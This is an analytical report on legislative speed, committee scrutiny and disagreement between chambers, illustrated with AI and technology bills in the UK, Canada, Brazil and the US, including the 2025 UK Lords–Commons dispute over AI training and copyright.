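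The task suited a fast law because everyone could see whether a border officer in Portugal was able to read a certificate from Finland, and because the law had a narrow purpose and an expiry date. The data retention directive, by contrast, created a permanent system whose main harm, the loss of privacy, was hard to see.

The US law on TikTok had a more mixed result. It required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the US market. The bill became law seven weeks after its introduction, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. Its sponsors had spent months on the text before introducing it, which may help to explain why it survived the legal challenge. But President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after the law's deadline, and a deal to restructure the business closed only in January 2026.

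Japan's AI Promotion Act is a weak example of a rushed law. The legislature passed it in three months, but the bill followed public preparation and wasn't really fast-tracked. In December 2025, the government adopted the national AI plan that the act calls for, and no court has struck the act down. The act shows that a legislature can pass an undemanding AI law that quickly without obvious damage, but not how a strict law would fare at the same speed.

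### What the general studies found

Eight laws are too few to show whether speed causes bad law, but a larger sample from Hungary seems to link the two. *The Quality of Hungarian Legislation 1998-2012* (Czibik and Tóth, 2014) uses parliamentary records to compare the government that took office in 2010 with earlier ones. The average time from a bill's introduction to the law's publication fell to 41 days in 2010–2012, from between 56 and 84 days under the previous governments. The share of laws amended within a year of publication was 26% in 2011 and 22% in 2012, up from 4–17% between 2006 and early 2010.

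Other changes in the same period could each have raised the amendment rate, even without the shorter timetable. Parliament passed about 19 laws a month under the new government, compared with 15 or fewer under any earlier one. Individual members, whose bills can skip ministerial and public consultation, introduced 30–50% of the new laws, up from 10–20%. The financial crisis may also have forced corrections.

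Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, tested the effect of time more directly. They collected more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK passed between 2006 and 2012, and estimated the monthly risk that parliament would amend each law. Their model allowed for the law's length, economic growth, the governing party's share of seats and later changes of government. The table converts their results into the change in risk when a bill spends twice as long in parliament.

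| Country | Risk of a first amendment | Risk of any amendment, including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| France | No clear effect | 15% lower |
| Hungary | 59% higher | 58% higher |
| Italy | 29% lower | 38% lower |
| UK | No clear effect | 15% higher |
| All four together | 7% higher (weak evidence) | No clear effect |

Laws that took longer to pass lasted better in Italy, as supporters of deliberation would expect, but worse in Hungary. The simple comparison for Hungary, covering much the same years, suggested the opposite. The Hungarian estimate needs caution because the same model implies that a shift to a more right-wing government multiplied a law's risk of being amended for the first time by 197. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the model could not properly separate the effects of the 2010 election from those of other factors.

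Evidence from a longer period in Hungary doesn't support either result. Among 738 laws from 1990 to 2014 that parliament amended within the same term, those that had taken longer to pass were neither more nor less heavily amended. The sample excludes laws that parliament never amended, so it cannot show whether haste makes a law more likely to be amended at all.

Brenner and Fazekas focused mainly on impact assessments, which set out a proposed law's likely effects before it passes. Across the four countries, laws with an assessment had a 32–42% lower risk of a first amendment. The pattern held in France and Italy, but there was no clear effect in the UK. In Hungary, where only 31 laws had an assessment, the risk was higher. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Fast-tracking often cuts both the work done before a bill reaches parliament and the number of days it spends there,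 and their result suggests that the earlier work may matter more.

Politics also affects how long a law lasts before it is amended. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined which significant US laws later Congresses amended. Laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Disagreement between the House and the Senate also affected durability, as did divided government, in which different parties control the presidency and at least part of Congress. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, their follow-up project likewise found that laws passed under divided government were amended sooner.

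A divided legislature usually takes longer to agree. If its laws are also amended sooner, slow passage will appear to make laws less durable even when the cause is the uneasy compromise behind them. The link between division and early amendment may not hold everywhere, since Brenner and Fazekas found that in their four countries, laws tended to be less durable when the main governing party held a larger share of seats.

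Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021), in *From Weber to Kafka*, studied a different kind of hurry, that of politicians who expect to leave office soon. In their theory, voters learn whether a new law is any good only when officials put it into practice. An incompetent politician can therefore gain a reputation as a reformer by passing a useless law, if the next election comes before voters find out.

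Suppose that half of politicians are competent and that half of those have a good reform to offer. The model's formula then gives these results for the incompetent ones:

- If there is more than a two-thirds chance of exposure before the election, they pass nothing.
- At a 50% chance, they pass a useless law 17% of the time.
- At a 20% chance, they do so 39% of the time.

Each useless law also adds to the officials' workload, which slows down the discovery of the next one.

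To test the theory, Gratton and colleagues analysed the text of 75,865 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016. When Italian politics became much less stable around the end of the Cold War, Parliament's output rose from about 261,000 words a quarter to 475,000. Sentences became 21% longer, and references to other laws, which make a text harder to follow, almost doubled. In parliaments that ended early, less competent members, as measured by their earnings outside politics, introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws.

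This is good evidence that short political horizons encourage poor drafting. It doesn't test the effect of how long a law takes to pass, although Gratton and colleagues observe that parliament debated the later laws more briefly. Clear drafting is also only part of a law's quality, since a clearly written law can still be harmful.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Rushed bills differ from slow ones in more than speed. Some pass quickly because of an emergency. Emergencies bring hard problems and frighten legislators, so the resulting laws might turn out badly even with more time. Other bills pass quickly because nobody objects to them. Slow bills tend to be longer, more complex and more contested, which gives later governments more to amend and opponents more reason to sue.

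A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose a legislature passes 200 laws, and extra time reduces errors in both simple and contested bills.

| | Faulty laws among those passed fast | Faulty laws among those passed slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bills | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Contested bills | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All bills | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

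Someone who read only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that deliberation nearly doubles the number of faulty laws. If more of the fast bills were emergencies, the error could easily go in the other direction and make rushing look worse than it is.

Amendment counts are also an unreliable measure of a law's quality. The EU never amended the Data Retention Directive in the eight years before its annulment, so a study of amendments would have recorded it as durable. Conversely, a new government may amend a good law because it wants a different policy.

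### What a sound test would need

A sound test would begin with a complete list of laws, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. For the UK, the House of Lords Constitution Committee (2009) made a useful start by listing bills fast-tracked since 1974. Researchers could match each with a bill of similar length, subject and strictness that went through at normal speed.

Matching bills would still miss differences that nobody recorded, so the best evidence would come from bills that moved faster for reasons unrelated to their content. An unexpected election might provide such bills. When a UK election is called, the parties agree to hurry some unfinished bills through in Parliament's last few days and abandon the rest. They tend to pick the uncontroversial ones, so researchers would have to compare bills that had reached the same stage and had similar support. Gratton and colleagues used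 a related source of chance variation in Italy, where the size of a government's majority depends partly on luck and affects how long the parliament is likely to last.

The researchers would also need to record what scrutiny a bill missed, because four days in Parliament after a year of public drafts is very different from four days after a surprise announcement. They should record committee time, public consultation and impact assessments separately from the total number of days.

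People who did not know how quickly each law had passed could measure the results by reading its later amendments and court rulings. They would separate corrections of mistakes from policy changes and planned updates, and follow every law for the same length of time. Three years would be a sensible minimum, since Brenner and Fazekas found that the risk of a first amendment was highest in roughly the first 20 to 30 months. Court cases would need longer, as the data retention ruling shows.

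A study comparing rushed laws with normal ones would have to be large. If 10% of normal laws and 15% of rushed ones needed correction, researchers would need about 680 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No country has passed anywhere near that many laws on AI, or rushed that many on technology of any kind. Researchers would have to study laws in general, from several countries, and then check whether the results differ for technology laws.

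## Committee scrutiny of technology and AI bills

In most legislatures, committees are mainly responsible for finding and correcting mistakes in bills. Research on the UK suggests that committees change laws more than the official vote counts imply. A bill can also undergo long committee study and never become law, as happened to Canada's first AI bill.

### What a committee does

An inquiry usually starts with a call for written evidence. The committee then chooses witnesses and questions them at hearings, and its staff draft a report for members to amend and approve. By convention, the UK government replies within two months and says which recommendations it accepts.

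A committee in charge of the bill itself also amends the text line by line and votes on whether each clause should stay.

*Still deviant?* (Holden Bates, Thompson and colleagues) explains that select committees in the House of Commons mainly hold the government to account, while public bill committees work on legislation. Select committees are permanent, so their members can build up knowledge of a subject. A public bill committee exists for only one bill, and the MPs who amend a technology bill may know little about technology.

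Pre-legislative scrutiny partly makes up for this, because a select committee or a joint committee of both Houses examines the draft bill. Caygill (2024), in *Building Legislative Capacity*, argues that this scrutiny can give committees more influence over a process that the government dominates, but that researchers know little about how it affects the final law.

### How much UK committees change

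Bill committees look almost powerless when judged by whose amendments succeed. Opposition and backbench MPs succeed with only 0.6% of the amendments they propose there, compared with 99.9% for the government, according to LSE's *Book Review* of Louise Thompson's *Making British Law* (2015).

Thompson thinks these figures are misleading because ministers prefer to make changes under their own names. A minister will often resist an amendment in committee, promise to think about it, and bring back a government version at report stage. Thompson's *Written evidence (LEG0058)* draws on a study of more than 140 government bills and 30,000 amendments. Between 2000 and 2012, ministers attributed more than 1,400 report-stage amendments to committee debate, or about ten per bill, compared with about three per bill in a study published in 1974.

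Hearings seem to help committees improve bills. Since 2006–07, Commons bill committees have routinely taken evidence before starting on the text. In 2008 an MP asked a judge, Lady Justice Smith, whether she would change anything else in a health bill. She replied that certain members of professional disciplinary panels should be "legally qualified", not "professionally qualified" as the bill had it. No MP had raised this at second reading. The opposition proposed the change, and the minister brought it back at report stage, where it passed.

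MPs proposed about 50% more amendments in committees that took evidence. Their amendments succeeded no more often than before, but ministers also proposed about 50% more. Some of the increase may be because the bills that had hearings were already more contentious.

In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues traced where changes to bills came from. They took all 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012 and grouped those with similar effects. This let them match an idea an opposition member raised in committee with a government amendment made months later. Where changes appear to come from depends heavily on how amendments are counted.

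| What counts as success for members outside the government | Result |
|---|---|
| Parliament agreed to the amendment | 125 of 3,475 (3.6%) |
| Parliament agreed to it and did not later overturn it | 26 of 3,475 (0.7%) |
| The proposal contributed to a change, whoever moved the final amendment | 294 of 1,864 groups (16%) |

The 16% figure probably understates their influence on the bills, because many amendments were never meant to pass. Members use "probing" amendments to make a minister explain what a clause is for. The study also found that 60% of the government amendments with real policy content followed pressure from other parliamentarians. However, the sample of 12 bills is small, and one bill pushed up the later figures. The count also covers every stage in both Houses, so this influence can't all be attributed to committees.

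Russell and Gover (2017), in *Legislation at Westminster*, describe "six faces of parliamentary power", some of which don't show up in amendments. A minister who expects trouble in Parliament may drop or soften a proposal before the bill is introduced. The evidence for this comes largely from more than 120 interviews with people who worked on the 12 bills. They were well placed to know about changes that ministers made in advance, but nobody can reliably count those changes.

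Select committees have a harder task, since the government is free to ignore their reports. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied seven of them over the period 1997–2010. The Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees* reports their estimate that select committees produced almost 1,500 reports in those years, with about 19,000 recommendations aimed at central government. According to an article on an LSE blog, departments formally accept about 40% of recommendations from the committees that shadow them and nearly 90% of those from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending.

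Acceptance is a weak measure, as Benton and Russell warn, because a department can accept a recommendation and never carry it out. Committees can also raise their acceptance rate by making easy requests. The Home Affairs Committee claimed a success rate of 57% (152 of 265 recommendations) in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Committee in 2012–13 published* (2014), but it was assessing its own work.

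### The UK Online Safety Bill

The Online Safety Act, which requires social media and search companies to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, took unusually long to prepare. The government published its first policy paper in April 2019, its full consultation response in December 2020 and the draft bill in May 2021 (Woodhouse 2022, *Regulating online harms*).

A joint committee then examined the draft. It published its report on 14 December 2021, and the government replied on 17 March 2022 (UK Parliament, *Draft Online Safety Bill (Joint Committee)*). The reply, *Government response to the Joint Committee report on the draft Online Safety* (2022), says that ministers incorporated 66 of the committee's recommendations. The table lists some of the main ones.

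| What the committee wanted | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Priority offences listed in the bill itself | Agreed, so that duties on illegal content could start sooner |
| Action on fraudulent advertising | Added a duty for the largest and riskiest services |
| Children kept away from pornography sites | Extended the bill to all services that publish pornography |
| Senior executives held to account | Brought forward criminal penalties for failing to give the regulator information |
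| A bill rebuilt around a few safety objectives | Refused, saying this would give the regulator unprecedented power and create legal uncertainty |
| Binding codes of practice | Refused, saying companies should be free to use other methods that work |

The figure of 66 is the government's own count, in which a redrafted definition and a major new duty have equal weight. Still, several of these changes were substantial. The government kept its overall design and accepted additions to it, roughly as one would expect from ministers who had already spent two years on the policy.

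A Commons select committee examined the same draft separately. The government accepted eight of the committee's key recommendations, according to *MPs urge clarity on ‘costly’ new Online Safety Bill scrutiny*.

Ministers were less receptive once the bill was formally before the Commons. In *The Government must start listening to concerns on Online Safety Bill*, Full Fact complained that the minister, Chris Philp, repeatedly agreed with amendments in principle and then refused to accept them. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was not neutral, because it wanted changes to the bill. Thompson's research suggests that such refusals are sometimes temporary, and the government did make large changes later. In November 2022 it dropped the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults.

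The act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, four and a half years after the first policy paper. The government spent 25 of those 54 months preparing the draft. Scrutiny of the draft and the rewriting that followed took ten, and the bill then spent 19 in Parliament, including a break of several months while the Conservative Party changed prime ministers. The joint committee therefore accounts for at most ten of the 54 months. Listing the offences in the bill recovered some of that time, because ministers did not have to list them in regulations after the act passed.

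All this work left a gap for AI chatbots. The draft was 18 months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Parliament was still considering the bill for almost 11 months afterwards. In November 2024 Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), after incidents that included the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot.

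Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can produce pornography. A chatbot that meets none of these conditions and only talks to one person at a time falls outside the act. Ministers later sought a separate power to deal with this gap.

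In its 2022 reply, the government repeatedly called the bill "future-proofed". The bill's general duties were fairly flexible, but its definitions described the social media and search services of 2021, and a flexible duty does not apply to a service outside the definitions. A committee examining an AI bill could usefully test its definitions against hypothetical products as well as existing ones.

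### Canada's bill ran out of time

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the government to define that term later in regulations. The Commons sent the bill to its industry committee in April 2023, and hearings started that September.

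The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, then announced major amendments, including a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose AI. The committee did not receive the full wording until late November, after witnesses had spent two months commenting on a text that the government already intended to change.

The committee moved on to line-by-line review in spring 2024. It began with the privacy provisions, stalled on them, and never reached the AI part. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill almost 31 months after it was introduced.

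Scrutiny had found real defects. Critics objected that the original bill said too little about what it covered, and the minister's amendments partly answered them. But nobody voted on those amendments, so they had no legal effect. The bill also combined AI and privacy, so a dispute over one held up the other.

### Brazil's bill is still waiting

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would sort AI systems by risk and place stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. In the Senate, a temporary committee dealt with nearly 200 amendments. Party groups reached a deal, and the full Senate passed the bill under an urgent procedure on 10 December 2024, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. Even so, the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the text did not go to the Chamber of Deputies until 17 March 2025.

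The Chamber set up a special committee of 33 deputies. Its work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025), set hearings for June to September 2025, followed by a report and a vote. The committee held the hearings on schedule. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, is responsible for the report. He drafts the committee's opinion and proposes changes to the text.

*Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) analysed the sessions with outside speakers. Business supplied 33.1% of the speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the scientific and technical community 15%. The mix varied a lot from day to day. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from business and none from civil society or universities.

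The hearings produced some new ideas, such as shared computing infrastructure and bioethics committees for digital health. They also reopened basic questions covered by the text the Senate had already passed, including how to define AI, whether to create a new regulator, and whether developers should pay copyright holders for training on their work or only for commercial use. It was reasonable for a second chamber to hear from people again, but this left the rapporteur with more disputes to settle than a simple check of the Senate's text would have.

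The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with Ribeiro that the report would appear on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May, but both dates were missed. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. In June Motta made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, while Ribeiro was still writing the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

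On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, almost two years after the Senate vote, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

Other bodies have started to act while the bill is pending. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a different Chamber committee approved a narrower bill on consumers' rights, including human review of automated decisions. TozziniFreire describes a rule from the Federal Council of Medicine, in force since August 2026, that bars AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. Such rules protect some people sooner than the bill would, but they leave companies with different requirements in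 each sector and cover only subjects that have an active regulator.

### Why only one of the three became law

| | UK | Canada | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the committee examined | A draft | A bill the minister was rewriting | A bill the Senate had passed |
| Deadline | December 2021, set by Parliament | None | Agreed dates in May 2026, missed |
| Who had to produce the next text | The government | The committee, clause by clause | One rapporteur |
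| Result | Act in October 2023 | Died in January 2025 | No committee report by August 2026 |

The UK committee had to report by a fixed date, and the government then had to respond publicly and produce a revised bill. The government could also rewrite its draft without winning a vote on each change. In Canada and Brazil, committee members could keep studying the bill without anyone having to put a final text to a vote.

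Political support may have mattered more than the deadline. The UK government had a large majority and wanted the bill, so it could keep to a timetable. Canada had a minority government, and no single party controls Brazil's Chamber. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of good procedure from that of political support, but they do suggest that it is a warning sign when a committee has finished its hearings and has no date for voting on a text.

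### Common failures and attempted remedies

Thompson finds in *Do committees make a difference?* that committees change bills considerably more when their members know the subject and use hearings well. Thompson also notes in *While far from perfect, the work of bill committees* that MPs lack training and help in drafting amendments. Such knowledge and support matter for AI bills because a small error in a definition can leave a whole class of products outside the law.

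Some legislatures have set up offices to advise them on technology. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, now does similar work. The UK Parliament has had its own science and technology office since 1989. Thompson's finding is indirect evidence that such offices help. A proper test would compare similar bills with and without their advice.

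AI tools may relieve staff of some routine work. The US House has software that shows how a bill would change existing law, and Brazil's Chamber uses a system called Ulysses to sort bills and public comments. Judging a committee's influence is harder to automate. The Audit's *Are Parliamentary Committees Underachieving?* had two AI models rate, from one to ten, how much Canadian committees had changed bills that became law. Their average ratings were 6.46 and 2.85. Faster reading would probably not have sped up Brazil's bill, which was delayed by disagreement among politicians.

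**Lobbying.** A long inquiry favours organisations that can afford to attend throughout, and companies facing new duties gain from the delay even if they persuade nobody. Publishing a list of speakers helps outsiders spot an unbalanced hearing, but the list does not cover private meetings. In Brazil, an open letter from civil society groups, Transparência Brasil's *Urgency of transparency and greater participation of civil society*, made the more useful request that the rapporteur publish the new text early enough for people to study it before the vote.

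In the UK, the government strongly influences who gives evidence to bill committees. Thompson reports that MPs often describe the witnesses as "the usual suspects", and that some witnesses repeat what they told an earlier inquiry into the same bill.

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate's majority leader, held nine private forums on AI with executives, researchers and campaigners. The forums led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024 but no comprehensive bill. Senators may well have learned something, but in a general discussion they did not have to choose between two wordings of a clause, as they would when amending a bill.

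A tight timetable can also waste good hearings. In the Commons, oral evidence may finish on a Tuesday and line-by-line work begin on the Thursday, leaving MPs one day to turn the evidence into amendments. Governments add to the problem by making big changes to bills late. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process* (2022) found that late changes were becoming more common while the Commons was spending less time on government bills.

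A US committee chair can hold up a bill alone by declining to schedule it, and a Brazilian rapporteur can do so by delaying the report. A majority of US House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but this seldom works because it requires members of the majority party to defy their leaders.

An automatic deadline puts less strain on party loyalty. Canadian committees have 60 sitting days to report on a bill from an individual member. If they miss that deadline, which can be extended once, the House treats the bill as reported without amendment. The rule did not apply to the AI act, which was a government bill. Such a rule prevents a committee from holding a bill indefinitely, but it can also send a bad bill forward without corrections. A very short deadline is worse. Australia's Senate committee, for example, allowed a single day for submissions on the social media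 law. A sensible timetable would fix the date of the final report and reserve a week or two between the hearings and the first votes.

### AI bills in the US Congress

In the United States, a bill approved by a congressional committee may still not become law. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. That bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

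At the same meeting, the committee approved the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The bill passed the Senate but also died when that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and it became law that May. It was much easier to revive than a general AI law because it dealt with one familiar harm and had support from both parties.

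The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so an AI bill still in committee in early December 2026 has about four weeks to pass both chambers, mostly during the holiday season. This applies to broad proposals, such as the Great American AI Act, as well as narrow ones. Sponsors of any bill that does not pass in time will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where the committees may have different chairs and will not be bound by earlier hearings.

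## Disagreement between two chambers

A bill that gets out of committee usually has to pass a second chamber, where members may want a different law or none at all. George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money set out the standard theory in *Bicameralism* (1997). A second chamber has a political effect because its members can block changes they oppose. It can also make lawmaking more efficient, because a second examination may improve a bill even when both chambers want the same thing.

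A second chamber with a veto can narrow the range of possible changes to a law but cannot widen it. Suppose members rate the strictness of AI law from 0 to 10, and the existing law is at 4. A chamber whose typical member prefers 7 will accept anything from 4 to 10, because every point in that range is at least as close to 7 as the existing law is. If the second chamber prefers 5, it will accept only 4 to 6, so a bill must fall in that range to pass both. If the second chamber instead prefers 3, it will accept only 2 to 4. No change then suits both chambers, and the existing law stays in place, although both would prefer a different one.

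The benefit of a second chamber's review depends on how independent it is of the first chamber's. If each chamber misses a particular drafting fault 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. The gain is smaller if the second chamber hears the same witnesses and relies on the same advice.

Tsebelis and Money treat the exchange of a bill between chambers as bargaining. A chamber that loses more from each extra round has more reason to give way, so the rules on how long each side can hold out affect the final text.

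### How long the Lords can hold out

Under the Parliament Acts, the House of Lords can delay most Commons bills by about a year. To override the Lords, the Commons has to pass the bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its second reading in the first session and its final Commons vote in the second. For bills that deal only with taxation or public spending, the limit is one month.

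The Parliament Acts do not apply to a bill that starts in the Lords, as the Data (Use and Access) Bill did. If that bill had fallen, the government would have had to introduce a new one in the Commons and then take at least another year to override the Lords.

Either House can avoid double insistence, which would kill the bill, by proposing a substitute, even a very modest one.

The Commons also has financial privilege, the right to the last word on taxation and spending. The Speaker or a deputy decides whether a Lords amendment engages this privilege. MPs can waive the privilege and accept the amendment. If they reject the amendment, they give its cost as their only reason, and by convention the Lords do not insist on it, though they can propose an alternative.

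### The dispute over AI and copyright

In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. Its preferred option was to let developers train AI models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Writers, musicians and other creators objected. They also wanted developers to disclose which works they had used, because copyright owners cannot sue over a breach they don't know about.

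The data bill was already in the Lords, and Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House without a party, used it to take up their case. In January 2025 the Lords added clauses on compliance with copyright law and disclosure of training data, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). The Commons removed them. On 7 May the Commons added duties requiring the government to publish an economic impact assessment within 12 months and to report on the use of copyright works in AI development, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025).

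Ping-pong began five days later. The table combines the Lords votes in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) with Commons votes from TheyWorkForYou and from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025). The last row comes from Westminster Brief, which republishes Hansard.

| Date in 2025 | House | Decision | Vote | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Add Kidron's first amendment | 145–126 | UK Parliament |
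| 12 May | Lords | Propose Amendment 49B | 272–125 | UK Parliament |
| 14 May | Commons | Reject 49B | 297–168 | Beyond the Vote |
| 19 May | Lords | Propose 49D instead | 289–118 | UK Parliament |
| 22 May | Commons | Reject 49D | 195–124 | Beyond the Vote |
| 2 June | Lords | Propose 49F instead | 242–116 | UK Parliament |
| 3 June | Commons | Reject 49F | 317–185 | Beyond the Vote |
| 4 June | Lords | Insist on 49F | 221–116 | UK Parliament |
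| 10 June | Commons | Insist on rejecting 49F, but offer other changes | 303–189 | TheyWorkForYou |
| 11 June | Lords | Accept the Commons changes | No vote | Westminster Brief |

UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments* gives the wording of each version. Amendment 49B would have given ministers 12 months from the act's passage to put draft regulations before Parliament. The regulations would have required AI developers with a significant number of UK users to publish information about their training data and identify their web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites. Developers would also have had to give copyright owners a way to find every work of theirs that the developer had used. Companies that broke the rules could have faced fines.

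The Chair ruled that 49B engaged financial privilege, as Westminster Brief records, and the Commons rejected it on that ground alone.

Kidron's next version, 49D, left out the detailed rules on crawlers and made enforcement optional. It also extended the deadline for draft regulations to six months after the government's report on copyright and AI. The Chair again ruled that the amendment engaged financial privilege. One MP complained that saying ministers "may" provide for enforcement did not oblige them to spend anything, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), but the ruling stood.

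In the same debate Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he regretted having named a preferred option in the consultation and no longer believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together. He announced working groups of creators and technology companies. Kyle spoke for 33 minutes of the debate, which was limited to an hour.

The third version, 49F, no longer required regulations. Within three months of the report, ministers would have had to publish a draft bill on transparency and send it to a committee for pre-legislative scrutiny. This time the Chair found no issue of financial privilege, so the Commons had to give a substantive reason. It said a separate statement to Parliament was unnecessary and that three months was too soon to require draft legislation.

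Over three rounds, a duty on companies, backed by fines, had shrunk to a duty on ministers to publish a draft. Kidron was trying to meet the government's objections, but financial privilege also favoured the weaker duty, because enforcing a rule against companies costs public money, while publishing a document costs very little.

### Avoiding double insistence

On 4 June Kidron asked the Lords to insist on 49F. The minister, Baroness Jones, warned that they were risking the whole bill. Kidron replied that the Lords had not insisted on any amendment before, so only the Commons could cause double insistence. The Commons could instead accept 49F or offer a substitute, and she promised to accept whatever it did, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*.

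Ministers called the risk to the bill unprecedented. A peer replied that 14 bills starting in the Lords had gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong since 1997, two of them through five, as Westminster Brief records. Kidron's majority still fell that day to 105, from 171 on 19 May. Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had not previously voted with the government on the issue, did so this time, partly because he feared losing the bill.

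The Commons avoided double insistence by offering some changes of its own when it rejected 49F again. On 11 June Lord Berkeley, a composer, proposed another version. It would have amended copyright law so that developers had to list the works they used unless they had a licence for them. Copyright owners could have enforced this themselves in court, at little cost to the government.

The Conservatives, the main opposition party, said they wanted to avoid further protracted rounds, and Kidron kept her promise not to press the matter. Berkeley withdrew the amendment, saying that "enough probably is enough", and the bill passed.

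In Tsebelis and Money's terms, the government looked like the impatient side. It had other measures in the bill to deliver and had warned that delay could endanger the EU's approval for personal data to flow freely to the UK. But many peers, although they had the formal power to hold out, were even less willing to be responsible for killing a bill the elected House wanted.

### What the delay won

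The impact assessment and the report were already in the bill before ping-pong began. The Lords' earlier votes had probably helped to put them there, since the minister Chris Bryant told MPs that the government had added them in response to concerns about copyright. The month of ping-pong itself had more limited results, which Bryant listed in the debate that Westminster Brief records:

- The deadline for both documents came forward from 12 months after the act's passage to nine.
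- The report had to cover the enforcement of any new rules and AI systems developed abroad.
- Ministers had to make a progress statement to Parliament within six months, unless they had already published both documents.

The Lords did not win the transparency duty, a power for ministers to create one later, or a date for a bill.

Ping-pong delayed the act by 30 days and brought the report's deadline forward by three months. Since ministers used all the time they had, the report probably appeared about two months earlier than it would have if the Lords had given in on 12 May.

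The disagreement also delayed the rest of the bill, including an offence of creating sexual deepfakes and a way to preserve data for bereaved parents. The government said the act would save the National Health Service 140,000 hours of staff time a year. A month's delay would have meant losing nearly 12,000 of those hours if the savings had started straight away, but many provisions needed further regulations before they took effect. Despite fears that EU approval would be lost, the European Commission renewed it in December 2025.

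Ping-pong also took up a lot of debating time. By 11 June the Lords had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on the previous four rounds. Many speeches repeated earlier arguments.

### Was the government right to wait?

Both sides said they wanted transparency, but they disagreed about whether Parliament should commit ministers to it before ministers had finished considering the about 11,500 responses to the consultation.

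Ministers argued that transparency, licensing, enforcement and technical standards depended on each other, so Parliament should deal with them together. Kyle also warned that the UK could not easily control what companies did abroad. When MPs pointed to the Digital Economy Act 2010 as an example of quick action on copyright, Bryant replied that the next government had never implemented most of it.

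Kidron thought that further process would benefit the companies already using the works. She told the Lords that "inaction is a powerful tool in politics". Her supporters asked why ministers would not at least take a power they could use later. Baroness Jones said ministers' existing powers were enough.

The value of waiting depended on what ministers would learn. On 18 March 2026, the last day the act allowed, they published the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the impact assessment. The report is 125 pages long and the assessment 52, according to the lawyers Berry and Huang. The government confirmed that it no longer preferred an exception for AI training with an opt-out. This was useful to anyone who thought the original plan was a mistake, although Kyle had already backed away from it during ping-pong.

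The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares the four options from the consultation but puts no monetary value on their costs and benefits and recommends none of them. The government said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the changes would meet its objectives.

The assessment gives some support to Kidron's argument. It describes a survey by an artists' organisation in which 22% of respondents knew that developers had used their work to train AI and 63% were unsure. It also supports Kyle's point about foreign companies, because the government knew of no training of the most advanced general-purpose models in UK data centres. Kidron's amendments would have covered foreign developers with many UK users, but might have been difficult to enforce against them.

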